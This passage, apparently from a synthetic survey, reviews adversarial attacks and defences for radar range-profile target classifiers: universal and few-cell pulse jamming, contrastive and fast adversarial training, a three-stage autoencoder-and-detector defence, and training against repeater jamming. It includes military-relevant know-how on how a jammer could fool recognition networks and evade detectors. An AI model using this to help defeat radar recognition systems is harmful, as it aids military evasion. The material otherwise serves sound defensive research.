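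An attacker who cannot recompute the perturbation as the aircraft turns can use a universal one. It is still hard to deliver, because the jammer's signal and the radar echo add as waves, so the result depends on their relative phase. A pulse of amplitude 0.03 in a range cell that holds 0.10 can produce anything from 0.07 to 0.13. To control the phase at 3 GHz, the attacker would have to know the distances involved to within about a centimetre. Otherwise, the jammer cannot reliably raise one cell and lower the next, as a gradient attack requires.

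Strong pulses in a few cells avoid much of this problem. Du, Cong and colleagues (2022) searched for the most vulnerable cells with differential evolution, a method that repeatedly recombines candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. A jammer would then inject a pulse of a chosen strength into each of those cells. The attack worked on four types of network originally designed for photographs. Gao and colleagues consider this the most physically realistic of the four studies but note that it does not account for changes in the target's orientation.

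Adversarial training that allows only small changes to each range cell may offer little protection against such pulses. Peng and colleagues found that PGD training on SAR images gave almost no protection against added reflectors, which also make large changes in a few places.

### Three aircraft and ten vehicles

Three of the four studies used measured profiles of the same three aircraft: the Yak-42, the An-26 and a Cessna Citation business jet. With so few classes, the results are hard to generalise. The aircraft also differ greatly in size, so the number of cells a target covers is a strong clue to its class, at least when its approximate orientation is known. Small changes to individual cells cannot easily disguise the target's length. A network tested on three aircraft of similar length might be much less robust.

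With three equally common classes, a classifier that ignores its input is right a third of the time, so a robust accuracy of 40% would be a much weaker result here than on the ten-class MSTAR task.

Huang and colleagues instead used profiles derived from MSTAR. One way to make such profiles is to reverse the image formation to recover the radar's frequency measurements, then apply a one-dimensional inverse Fourier transform at each viewing angle. With range cells of about 25 cm, a 7 m tank covers at most 28 cells. Those cells also contain echoes from the ground beside the tank, and the profile loses the outline of the tank's shadow.

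Deriving profiles this way can also make a test too easy. In the imaging model of Peng and colleagues, a chip has 85 samples in angle across about 3 degrees, so one chip can yield up to 85 profiles of the same vehicle from nearly the same direction. If the developer splits the profiles at random, close copies end up in both the training and test sets. Keeping all the profiles from one chip in the same set would prevent the most obvious overlap.

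### Adversarial training with an N-pair loss

The first published defence appears to be *A Contrastive-Based Adversarial Training Algorithm for HRRP Target Recognition* (2023). It adds the N-pair loss, a form of contrastive loss, to adversarial training. In its standard form, the loss compares the feature vector f of one profile with a vector f⁺ from the same class and one vector fᵢ from each of the other N − 1 classes:

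L = log( 1 + Σᵢ exp(f · fᵢ − f · f⁺) )

The loss is small when f is much more similar to its own class than to any other. With three aircraft, each profile has one partner and two negatives. A Yak-42 profile with a similarity of 2 to its Yak-42 partner and 0 to both negatives has a loss of log(1 + 2e⁻²) ≈ 0.24. If an attack lowers the Yak-42 similarity to 1 and raises the An-26 similarity to 1, the loss rises to log(1 + e⁰ + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.86.

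Training then pushes the features away from both wrong classes, more strongly from the nearer one, which is easier for an attacker to reach. The weight on each class is its exponential term divided by the whole sum inside the logarithm, which here gives 0.42 for the An-26 and 0.16 for the Cessna. Because the loss uses labels, it never pushes apart two profiles of the same aircraft.

According to the abstract, the method balances the feature space to smooth the decision boundary. This is plausible, since an attacker benefits when one class lies much closer to the boundary than the others. The loss also pulls together the features of range profiles from the same aircraft, which is difficult because a nose-on and a side-on profile may have almost nothing in common. Pairing profiles from similar angles would be easier to learn but would do less to make the network robust to changes of angle.

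The abstract reports better defence performance than traditional adversarial training algorithms, but it does not give the size of the improvement or name the dataset, the attacks or the perturbation budget. Any loss of clean accuracy is also unclear.

*Design method for signal modulation recognition oriented to adversarial robustness* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a different adversarial training loss on another kind of one-dimensional signal. It defended networks that recognise the modulation of radio signals by replacing the usual cross-entropy loss with one that widens the gap between classes, and by training on blends of signals. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, robustness rose by 7.07% on average over three attacks, while clean accuracy fell by 1.61%. The blending may account for part of that gain. A similar gain on range profiles is plausible but needs testing,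 because the task was not radar target recognition.

### Fast adversarial training and how it collapses

The second defence starts with fast adversarial training, which replaces the many steps of PGD with one. For each training example, the program draws a random change δ within the budget, computes one gradient at x + δ, and takes one large step:

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε )

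It then trains the network on x + δ. Each update needs two passes through the network, compared with eight for seven-step PGD.

The method can fail through what *Fast is better than free* (2020) calls catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training data. *SORA* (2026) adds that the drop takes only a few passes through the data, while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) points out that robust overfitting, by contrast, is gradual.

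A network trained against a single-step attack can become robust to the points that attack reaches but to little else, leaving it vulnerable to PGD. Suppose the loss along the attack direction is 0.1 at the unaltered input, rises to 3 halfway to the edge of the budget, and falls back to 0.1 at the edge. A single full step lands at the edge, where the loss is low, so training does not correct the peak, which PGD finds by taking smaller steps.

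The random start helps partly because it shrinks the perturbation. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proves that it reduces the perturbation's expected size, which keeps the attack closer to the region where a single gradient approximates the loss well. With the recommended step of α = 1.25ε, the typical l2 size is about 11% smaller than that of a full FGSM step. Even with the random start, training collapsed at larger budgets or when the step was too large. In the same paper's experiments on photographs, FGSM training without early stopping ended with 0.00% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ten-step PGD training.

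Developers can catch a collapse during training by running PGD on a small batch of the training data and stopping when accuracy drops. Other remedies add more noise, adapt the step size to each example or penalise abnormal adversarial examples. Researchers were still proposing explanations in November 2026, when *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* appeared.

Transfer attacks may miss a collapse altogether, so the 95.38% reported on MSTAR for UACL with fast adversarial training does not rule one out.

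Saving training time also matters less for range profiles than for photographs. A small network with 250 inputs trains quickly even with seven or ten attack steps, so PGD training would be practical in most cases. "Fast" refers only to training, and the finished classifier runs at the same speed either way.

### A three-stage defence

Shen, Chen and Zhong (2026), in *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*, combined fast adversarial training with a denoising autoencoder and an anomaly detector. The autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a clean profile from a corrupted one, processes the input before a lightweight classifier identifies the target. The anomaly detector then checks for signs of an attack.

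They examined the classifier's weaknesses with FGSM, PGD and a transfer attack, then tested the defence on 6,000 measured samples of three types of air target. The attack success rate fell to 9.2%, clean accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points, and the time needed to classify a profile rose by less than 20%. The extra time must come from the autoencoder and the detector. Such a small increase would make the method practical for radars with limited computing power.

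The abstract does not give the perturbation budget, the success rate before the defence, or which of the attacks the 9.2% refers to. If it is the FGSM figure, it could be a sign of collapse, since a collapsed network resists FGSM well. A low rate under PGD would be more convincing, but only if the attack used the gradients of the whole system.

The abstract also does not establish whether the attack was computed through all three stages, which matters because stages that look strong separately may not be strong together. Suppose, with invented figures, that adversarial training leaves an attack success rate of 30%, the autoencoder neutralises half of the remaining attacks and the detector catches 40% of the rest. The final rate is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 9%. This multiplication works only for an attacker who ignores the last two stages. An attacker who knows about them would look for a change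 that survives the autoencoder and avoids the detector:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(D(x + δ)), y ), subject to s(x + δ) ≤ t

Here D is the autoencoder, f is the classifier, s is the detector's score and t is the threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. The autoencoder is differentiable, so an attacker can run PGD through it. If the detector is also differentiable, the attacker can add a term to the loss that penalizes high scores. Adaptive attacks have already defeated detectors for photographs.

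The figures also depend on how rejected profiles are counted. If an attack succeeds only when the classifier errs and the detector misses it, a detector that rejected everything would reduce the success rate to zero. The loss of clean accuracy rules this out only if false alarms count as errors. In that case, and if the first two stages do not raise clean accuracy, the detector can reject at most about 2% of the clean profiles that the undefended classifier got right. If false alarms do not count, their rate could be much higher. Even a correct alarm leaves the target unidentified, which may be all an opponent wants.

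Sampling error is a smaller concern. If Shen and colleagues kept a fifth of the samples for testing, the 95% interval around 9.2% would be about ±1.6 points. But a radar can record many profiles of an aircraft within a second, and neighbouring ones can be nearly identical, in which case a random split would be an easier test than a new flight. Separate results for each stage, each attack and an unseen flight would show how much the defence adds to adversarial training alone.

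### Training for jamming is a different task

Shen and colleagues present their method as a solution for "anti-interference design". Resisting adversarial examples overlaps with resisting jamming, since both involve unwanted signals in the profile, but training a classifier to resist one does not necessarily make it resist the other.

In interrupted-sampling repeater jamming, a jammer records short slices of the radar's pulse and sends them back, which creates false targets. The receiver can remove the strongest jammed parts of the echo by setting them to zero. In the radar that Sun and colleagues model, the frequency of each pulse sweeps across 320 MHz in 100 microseconds, so zeroing part of the echo also leaves a gap in its spectrum. Regular gaps produce false copies of the target's range profile at regular distances. If the jamming repeats every 2 microseconds, the gaps are 6.4 MHz apart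 and the copies are c/(2 × 6.4 MHz) ≈ 23 m apart, so the copies of a 36 m aircraft's profile overlap the real one. If half of the spectrum survives, the nearest copies are about 64% as strong as the original.

Sun and colleagues gave the classifier both the profile and the echo that a single ideal reflector would produce with the same gaps, so that it could learn which peaks are likely to be copies. They trained it with the usual classification loss plus a supervised contrastive loss, which is closely related to the N-pair loss.

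Their measured data consist of 5,661 profiles of five types of civil aircraft, including the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. Each profile appears under 21 settings, one of them without jamming. The network trained on 15 settings and also faced the other six in testing:

| Version, measured data | Settings seen in training | Unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.26% | 89.00% |
| Without the reflector pattern | 96.68% | 85.33% |
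| Without the contrastive loss | 96.81% | 85.86% |
| Without either | 96.40% | 81.93% |

The best competing network reached 81.78% on unseen settings, so the full method leads by 7.22 points. (The paper's text gives 8.69 points, which is the lead over the third-best network.) The contrastive loss raises accuracy on unseen settings by a little over three points, with or without the reflector pattern. This is useful evidence that such a loss helps a range-profile classifier handle unfamiliar distortions. But the distortions were not adversarial, so the result provides little information about the size of the 2023 method's gains under attack.

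Real jamming often mixes several techniques. In *JointHRRP-Net*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulate four types of jamming, including repeater jamming, and add one to four of them to each profile, giving 15 combinations. Their network splits its internal features into a target branch and a jamming branch, and is designed to limit the information the two share. It then identifies both the target and the types of jamming present. They report that it outperforms earlier methods on both tasks at a range of jamming and noise levels, and that its features also help to reject unknown aircraft.

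Both jamming studies train for good average accuracy over a set of disturbances J:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_J [ L(θ, x + J, y) ]

Adversarial training replaces the average over J with a maximum over the permitted changes. Jamming can alter a profile far more than a budget of 8/255 allows, but the jammer in these experiments does not use information about the classifier to choose its signal. A network trained on such jamming might therefore tolerate large false echoes and still fail under a small change computed from its gradients. Small adversarial changes do not include false copies of an aircraft, so a network trained on them might still fail under jamming.

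The two kinds of training overlap when the jammer adapts to the classifier, as in the 2022 attack on a few range cells. Training against that attack would mean searching for the most damaging cells and pulse strengths for each profile, much as scatterer training searches for the most damaging reflectors on a SAR image. Neither HRRP defence paper mentions such a search in its abstract.

A simpler step would be for Sun and colleagues to use the data they already have and count a profile as correct only if the network identifies the aircraft under all six unseen settings, as if the jammer always picked the most damaging one. Given an average accuracy of 89%, this stricter figure could be anywhere from 34% to 89%. It would be 89% if the same 11% of profiles failed under every setting, but could be as low as 100 − 6 × 11 = 34% if different profiles failed each time.
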